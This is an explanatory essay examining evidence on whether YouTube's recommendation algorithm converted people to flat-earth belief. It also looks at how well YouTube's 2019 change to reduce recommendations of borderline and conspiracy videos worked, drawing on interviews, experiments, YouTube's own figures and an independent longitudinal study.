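In November 2018, Kelly Weill of the Daily Beast interviewed people at a flat-earth conference in Denver. One woman said she had converted after watching flat-earth videos for three straight days, according to Quartz's *YouTube’s autoplay function is helping convert people into Flat Earthers*. A man said the videos "came on autoplay" and that he had not searched for them, though he had been watching Alex Jones some months earlier.

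Chaslot responded to these interviews in a series of tweets that Tubefilter reported. He wrote that YouTube and Instagram were competing to convince people that the earth is flat because this produced watch time, which in turn produced advertising. He added that the real danger of AI was not that it would become self-conscious but that "we trust it too much and slowly become imbeciles". He called flat-earthers "the canaries in the coal mine".

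Asheley Landrum, who studies science communication at Texas Tech University, had interviewed flat-earthers more systematically. Of 30 people she spoke to at a 2017 conference, 29 said they had changed their minds about the shape of the earth after watching YouTube videos, HuffPost reports. The other had come with his daughter and son-in-law, who had seen the videos and told him about them, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2019). Most had been watching videos about other conspiracies, such as 9/11 and the moon landing, when YouTube offered them flat-earth videos. Some said they had started watching to debunk the theory and ended up believing it.

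Twenty-nine out of 30 is a striking result even for a small sample. If the 30 had been chosen at random from the people at the conference, the true share would very probably be above 80 percent. The interviews are good evidence that YouTube was the usual way into this community. Many interviewees also remembered first coming across the subject through a recommendation rather than a search.

But Landrum interviewed only people who had ended up at a flat-earth conference, and viewers who laughed at the same videos had no reason to attend. The interviews therefore can't show what share of viewers were converted. If 1,000 people were converted, the interviews would sound the same whether 100,000 or 100 million had watched. Chaslot had no measured conversion rate either, and he assumed one when he later estimated how many people YouTube's change would save. Interviews also can't show what would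 have happened without YouTube, since some of these people might have found flat earth through a friend or another website.

Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami who studies conspiracy theories, thought it mattered that most of the interviewees were already watching other conspiracy videos. He told The Verge that flat-earth believers have to be predisposed to such beliefs. If so, YouTube was giving a new theory to people who already liked conspiracy theories, and the videos would have little effect on anyone else.

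Landrum's interviews support Uscinski's point about predisposition. According to KQED's *How Ridiculous Ideas Gain Traction. We're Looking at You, Flat Earth*, one man told her that he had started with videos YouTube suggested because of his interest in conspiracy theories. They were about the Illuminati, a supposed secret society, and the Sandy Hook school shooting. But a person with that predisposition can distrust the government for years without ever thinking about flat earth, and a recommendation may introduce the idea. Landrum said that YouTube's algorithms present information "to people who are going to be more susceptible to it", which is compatible with both Uscinski's view and Chaslot's.

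Chaslot also thought that people could be temporarily susceptible. He told the parliamentary committee about a friend of a friend, almost certainly Brian, who was very vulnerable because his father had died. The algorithm, he said, "takes advantage of one vulnerable moment". On this view, a predisposition can change over time, and someone who would have ignored a flat-earth video one year might watch it the next. This is a reasonable reply to Uscinski, but it rests on a single case that Chaslot knew about second-hand.

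Uscinski's objection is a stronger argument against the remark about canaries. Miners took canaries underground because the birds collapsed from gas that would soon harm the miners too. The comparison works only if flat-earthers are the first to suffer from something that threatens everyone. If they were already unusually inclined to believe conspiracy theories, their conversion is weak evidence of what YouTube does to other people.

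An experiment can test persuasion more directly, by changing the recommendations and then asking people their opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments on it with nearly 9,000 people. They gave some participants politically balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, drawn from real YouTube videos. The slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' opinions about policies such as gun control and the minimum wage.

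This is better evidence about persuasion than interviews with converts, because it includes the people whom the videos failed to convince. It strongly suggests that a few slanted recommendations don't change most viewers' minds. But people often already have opinions about gun control, while few have ever thought about whether the earth is flat. The exposure was also short. The woman in Denver said that her conversion took three days of continuous watching, and probably very few ordinary volunteers in an experiment would be willing to do that.

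## YouTube's January 2019 change and Chaslot's "historic victory"

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would "begin reducing recommendations" of borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and of "content that could misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were fake cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat, and plainly false claims about events such as the 9/11 attacks.

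YouTube expected the change to apply to less than 1 percent of its content. It would start with a very small set of videos in the United States and reach other countries as the system became more accurate. YouTube would not remove the videos. People could still find them through search, and a channel's subscribers might still see them in their recommendations.

Many people took YouTube's announcement as a promise to stop recommending conspiracy videos. The AFP news agency began its report, *YouTube demotes flat-earthers, conspiracy theorists* (2019), by saying that YouTube "will stop recommending" such videos, but later quoted the milder wording. The headline on Rosenblatt's article for NBC News was that YouTube would "no longer recommend" them. The Week's *YouTube says it'll try to stop recommending so many conspiracy theory videos* pointed out that the company had promised only to limit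 them.

A single flat-earth recommendation would show that YouTube had not stopped recommending such videos, but checking a reduction requires counts from before and after, and a list of the videos concerned. YouTube declined to specify which videos the policy covered, according to The Daily Beast's *YouTube Tweaks Algorithm to Fight 9/11 Truthers, Flat Earthers, Miracle Cures*. The Flat Earth Society condemned the decision, but told The Daily Beast that it had never relied much on social networks.

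### A score for each video

*YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories* (Thompson, 2020), a Wired article that VideoNuze reposted, describes how the new system worked. YouTube's policy staff wrote about three dozen questions for human evaluators. One was whether a video was inaccurate, misleading or deceptive, and evaluators could tick categories such as "urban legend". Up to nine people rated each video, and doctors rated the medical ones.

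Engineers used tens of thousands of rated videos to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new examples. It uses a video's title, description, comments and transcript, as well as what people tend to watch before and after it. These viewing patterns help the classifier distinguish debunking videos from the videos they debunk. A National Geographic video called "Round Earth vs. Flat Earth" has much the same vocabulary as a flat-earth video, but its viewers are more likely to go on to an interview with an astrophysicist than to a rant about the CIA and UFOs.

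The classifier scores each video on how likely it is to be borderline, and the recommendation system weighs that score along with many other signals. A high score makes a recommendation less likely, but other signals can outweigh it, so "reducing" was an accurate description.

The method works best where evaluators agree, and they can agree more easily about flat earth than about contentious political topics. A YouTube vice president told Thompson that videos on such political topics often were not marked as borderline, because the evaluators were divided.

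### Chaslot's thread

Chaslot responded two weeks later, on 9 February, in the Twitter thread that included the story of Brian. HuffPost's *Man Praises YouTube's Crackdown On Conspiracy Videos He Once Promoted* quotes his opening: "YouTube announced they will stop recommending some conspiracy theories such as flat earth." He added that he had worked on the AI that promoted them "by the *billions*", and called the decision a "historic victory". In November he had written of hundreds of millions of recommendations for flat earth alone. The new number covered several theories, but he gave no calculation for it either.

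Chaslot praised the decision because YouTube was changing the recommendation system. According to Packt Hub, he wrote that the company could have tried to make people "spend more time on round earth videos", but had chosen the harder course. Under the feedback loop he described, more popular astronomy videos might have pushed flat-earth videos down the list, but the system would still have rewarded whatever held people's attention, and another conspiracy theory could have taken their place.

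Rosenblatt understood him differently and reported that Chaslot thought the fix would have to include leading people to truthful videos as well as overhauling the system. Packt Hub's version is probably closer to what he meant, since it quotes him on this point. In both versions, he thought there was more to do. He called the change "only the beginning of a more humane technology" and ended by asking people who saw something wrong to say so.

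Besides Brian, the thread mentioned a man in Seattle who had killed his brother, believing him to be a lizard. Tyson (2019), in *YouTube video promotion AI change is a "historic victory"*, notes that the man's YouTube likes were public. They give some idea of what he had been watching, but they can't show that the videos led to the killing.

Chaslot expected the change to have a "huge impact" because the affected channels had billions of views, "overwhelmingly coming from recommendations". That is plausible, but YouTube had not published a breakdown of these channels' views by source.

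### Ten thousand to a hundred thousand people

In a tweet that Paste reproduces, Chaslot supposed that YouTube's decision would reduce views of such videos by between 1 billion and 10 billion, and that one person "falls for it" for every 100,000 views. He concluded that the change would prevent between 10,000 and 100,000 "falls".

He was open about the rate being an assumption ("if we assume"), but the answer depends on it entirely:

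| Assumed rate | 1 billion fewer views | 10 billion fewer views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person per 10,000 views | 100,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
| 1 per 100,000 (Chaslot's) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 per 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 per 10,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

Chaslot's claim that the change would "save thousands" still holds over most of the range if the rate is ten times lower than he assumed, but fails if the rate is a hundred times lower.

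The rate could also be too low. Mark Sargent, the flat-earth video maker, had 89,200 followers and nearly 1.2 million views on his most popular video. At Chaslot's rate, that video would have won over just 12 people. Many of his followers may have followed him for fun, but it would be surprising if the video had convinced so few people.

The number of views is a guess as well. Chaslot didn't say what period the 1 to 10 billion views covered, and the billions of views he mentioned were the channels' lifetime totals. He also didn't define a "fall". Brian stopped working and seeing his friends, while other people come to believe the earth is flat and carry on with their jobs. The rate must be much lower if only cases like Brian's count than if every new believer does. The estimate is best read as an illustration of how a tiny effect per view can add up on a very large site.

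### YouTube's 50 and 70 percent

In June 2019, YouTube reported in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* that watch time of borderline content from recommendations had fallen by more than 50 percent in the United States. That December, it reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* an average fall of 70 percent since January, after more than 30 changes to the recommendation system. The 70 percent includes the earlier fall.

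According to a footnote to the December post, YouTube compared the average for the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level when it first acted in January. The figure covers only the United States, and only recommendations from channels that the viewer did not subscribe to. It leaves out viewing that came from searches, subscriptions and links on other sites.

Suppose Americans had been spending 100 hours on borderline videos, 60 of them on recommended videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. A 70 percent fall would reduce those 60 hours to 18. If the other 40 hours stayed the same, the total would fall 42 percent, from 100 hours to 58.

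YouTube did not release the actual hours watched before or after the change. It said only that borderline content made up "a fraction of 1%" of what people watched in the United States, less than meditation videos. It also didn't publish a list of the videos. *YouTube to Remove Thousands of Videos Pushing Extreme Views*, a newspaper report reposted by the Information Professionals Association, says a spokesman declined to give specific data about which ones counted as borderline. Without a list, outsiders can't tell whether the figures include conspiracy videos that the classifier missed. If they don't, the real drop was probably smaller.

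The June announcement included two other changes relevant to Chaslot's complaints. YouTube said that when someone was watching a video close to breaking its rules, it might add videos from sources such as major news channels to Up Next. Chaslot had told the Daily Beast in 2018 that the system would not recommend videos arguing against flat earth to someone who believed in it, because that would reduce watch time. YouTube also said it would remove videos denying that well-documented violent events, such as the Sandy Hook school shooting, had happened. Flat-earth videos would stay up but get fewer recommendations.

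### "You will never see flat-earth videos"

Sargent noticed the change at once. He had uploaded more than 1,600 videos and told Thompson that YouTube had recommended them "constantly", but in January 2019 he began getting very few new viewers. Other flat-earthers told him the same had happened to them. He found that YouTube was now more often suggesting mainstream videos from CBS, ABC or *Jimmy Kimmel Live*, some of which mocked conspiracy theories. In April 2020 he said, "You will never see flat-earth videos recommended to you, basically ever."

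Sargent had no reason to flatter YouTube, and as a channel owner he could see where his viewers came from. His account is good evidence that YouTube sharply reduced its recommendations of flat-earth videos, which it had named as an example in its announcement. But Thompson gives no traffic figures for Sargent's channel, and flat earth might have been a special case. Checking whether YouTube also recommended other conspiracy theories less often required counting recommendations across a wider range of videos.

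### Eight million recommendations

Chaslot, then at the Mozilla Foundation, helped do that count with Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020) tracked Up Next for 15 months between October 2018 and February 2020, so it had data from before and after the announcement.

The researchers began with 250 of the most-subscribed English-language channels and followed recommendations until they had 12,000 channels. From these they selected 1,146 news and information channels, including the BBC, CNN and Fox News. Every day, their program opened the latest video from each channel and recorded the first 20 recommendations, for a daily total of up to 22,920. They kept each day's 1,000 most-recommended videos and analysed more than 8 million recommendations in all.

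This was a better test than Chaslot's 2017 crawl, which started from a search on the shape of the earth. The new test started from ordinary news videos, so it came closer to measuring what YouTube suggested to people who had shown no interest in conspiracy theories.

There were too many videos to watch, so the researchers trained their own classifier on about 1,100 examples. It used each video's title, description, tags, transcript and comments, with the comments counting most. When they checked it against 340 videos they had rated by hand, it found 86 percent of the conspiracy videos, and 78 percent of the videos it flagged were conspiracy videos. Some of the videos it wrongly flagged debunked conspiracy theories. To allow for such errors, the researchers counted a video with a 70 percent likelihood of being conspiratorial as 0.7 of a video.

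They calculated a raw share, which treats all recommendations equally, and a weighted share, which gives more weight to recommendations beside videos with many views. The weighting addresses one of the weaknesses of Chaslot's earlier rankings. At the end of 2018, the raw share peaked at almost 10 percent and the weighted share at 6 percent. A consistent decline began in April 2019, and the raw share briefly touched 3 percent at the beginning of June. The weighted share reached its low point in May and then rose steadily. By the end of the study, it was only 40 percent below its level at the time of YouTube's announcement.

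This is compatible with YouTube's 70 percent figure. YouTube measured how long real viewers watched videos it considered borderline, while the researchers counted how often an account with no history was recommended videos their classifier labeled conspiratorial. The periods also differed, since YouTube's figure stops in October 2019. But anyone who read only YouTube's announcements would have thought the problem was steadily shrinking, when by the weighted measure it had been growing since May.

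Faddoul and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the rise, but had no way to tell which applied. Video makers may have learned to get around the system, YouTube may have been automating work that people had done by hand, or it may have relaxed its criteria because viewers were complaining or watching less.

The change affected some channels far more than others. Ten channels, including that of David Icke, who claims that reptilians live among us, supplied more than 20 percent of all conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5 percent afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5 percent to 25 percent. Most of these five mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones, and the larger channels could draw viewers from mainstream channels, which helps explain why the weighted share recovered.

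The researchers found relatively few recommendations for videos about flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three subjects YouTube had named. YouTube more often recommended videos about ancient aliens, religious prophecies and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in government. The researchers took this as a sign that YouTube watched well-publicised subjects more closely. That fits Sargent's experience, but they did not publish separate before-and-after figures for flat earth. News channels may seldom have led to flat-earth videos even in 2018, so there may have been little to reduce.

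In the New York Times article *Can YouTube Quiet Its Conspiracy Theorists?*, Nicas (2020) fairly summarized the study as showing that YouTube was recommending conspiracy theories far less than before, but that its progress was uneven. YouTube objected that the study did not accurately reflect how its recommendations work or how people use the site. The researchers accepted part of this criticism, acknowledging that they had not captured personalized recommendations and could not say whether those had changed at the same pace. The improvement may have been smaller or larger for people who already watched conspiracy videos, the group Chaslot worried about most.

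Chaslot had a stake in the results. The paper cites his 2017 article as support for the feedback loop, and a high starting figure would have vindicated him. But he had also publicly called the change a historic victory, and the researchers credited YouTube with a real, though incomplete, reduction. YouTube published nothing comparable to the researchers' channel list, training examples and flagged videos, which they released so that other people could check their judgements.

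### "A losing battle"

Four months after his thread, Chaslot was still telling viewers to be wary of the videos in Up Next, The Next Web (2019) reported, and he published his own article in Wired in July. In his late 2019 talk, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he said that problems persisted despite the policy changes because platforms had little incentive to give up engagement. He objected to using one system to maximise engagement and another to enforce policy, because people can learn to exploit the gap between them. Some video makers, for example, turned off comments that might have exposed them. He wanted a single system that would pursue both aims.

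He was gloomier in EU DisinfoLab's profile of him, published in 2020 or later: "If the algorithm decides 70% of the views, it's a losing battle." He thought platforms would need outside pressure. The profile also wrongly states that YouTube took no action on flat-earth videos. It quotes Chaslot as saying YouTube changed its algorithm 30 times to address his concerns, and connects this with measures against terrorist content in 2017. But YouTube reported its 30 changes in December 2019, and they were meant to reduce recommendations of borderline content.

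### The policy since 2019

YouTube extended the policy to other English-speaking countries during 2019, then to Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. By March 2021 it applied in every market where the company operates, according to a YouTube leaflet on recommendations.

By then, sharing was a concern as well as recommendations. In August 2020, a video about a supposed "deep state" plot against Donald Trump got more than a million views within a day, helped by more than 53,000 shares on Facebook, before YouTube removed it. According to Tubefilter, Neal Mohan said in 2022 that YouTube had considered disabling the share button on borderline videos or breaking links to them, but worried that this might restrict viewers' freedom too much.

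In mid-2025, YouTube still described the policy on its website and cited the 70 percent fall from 2019. On another page, YouTube wrote that its recommendation systems "do not proactively recommend such content". That goes further than its original promise to "begin reducing" recommendations and is closer to the "stop recommending" of the 2019 headlines, but YouTube gave no new measurement to support it.

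In June 2025, Tubefilter reported that YouTube had loosened its moderation guidelines, partly to encourage political discussion. This could indirectly affect recommendations, because borderline content is defined as content that comes close to breaking the rules. When YouTube relaxes a rule, some videos it would once have removed may become borderline, and some borderline videos may no longer count as borderline. Flat-earth videos are less likely to be affected, because YouTube specifically named them as misinformation. The changes that YouTube logged for February and March 2026 concern which videos can carry advertising, including those showing 30-round gun magazines, and do not directly affect what it recommends.
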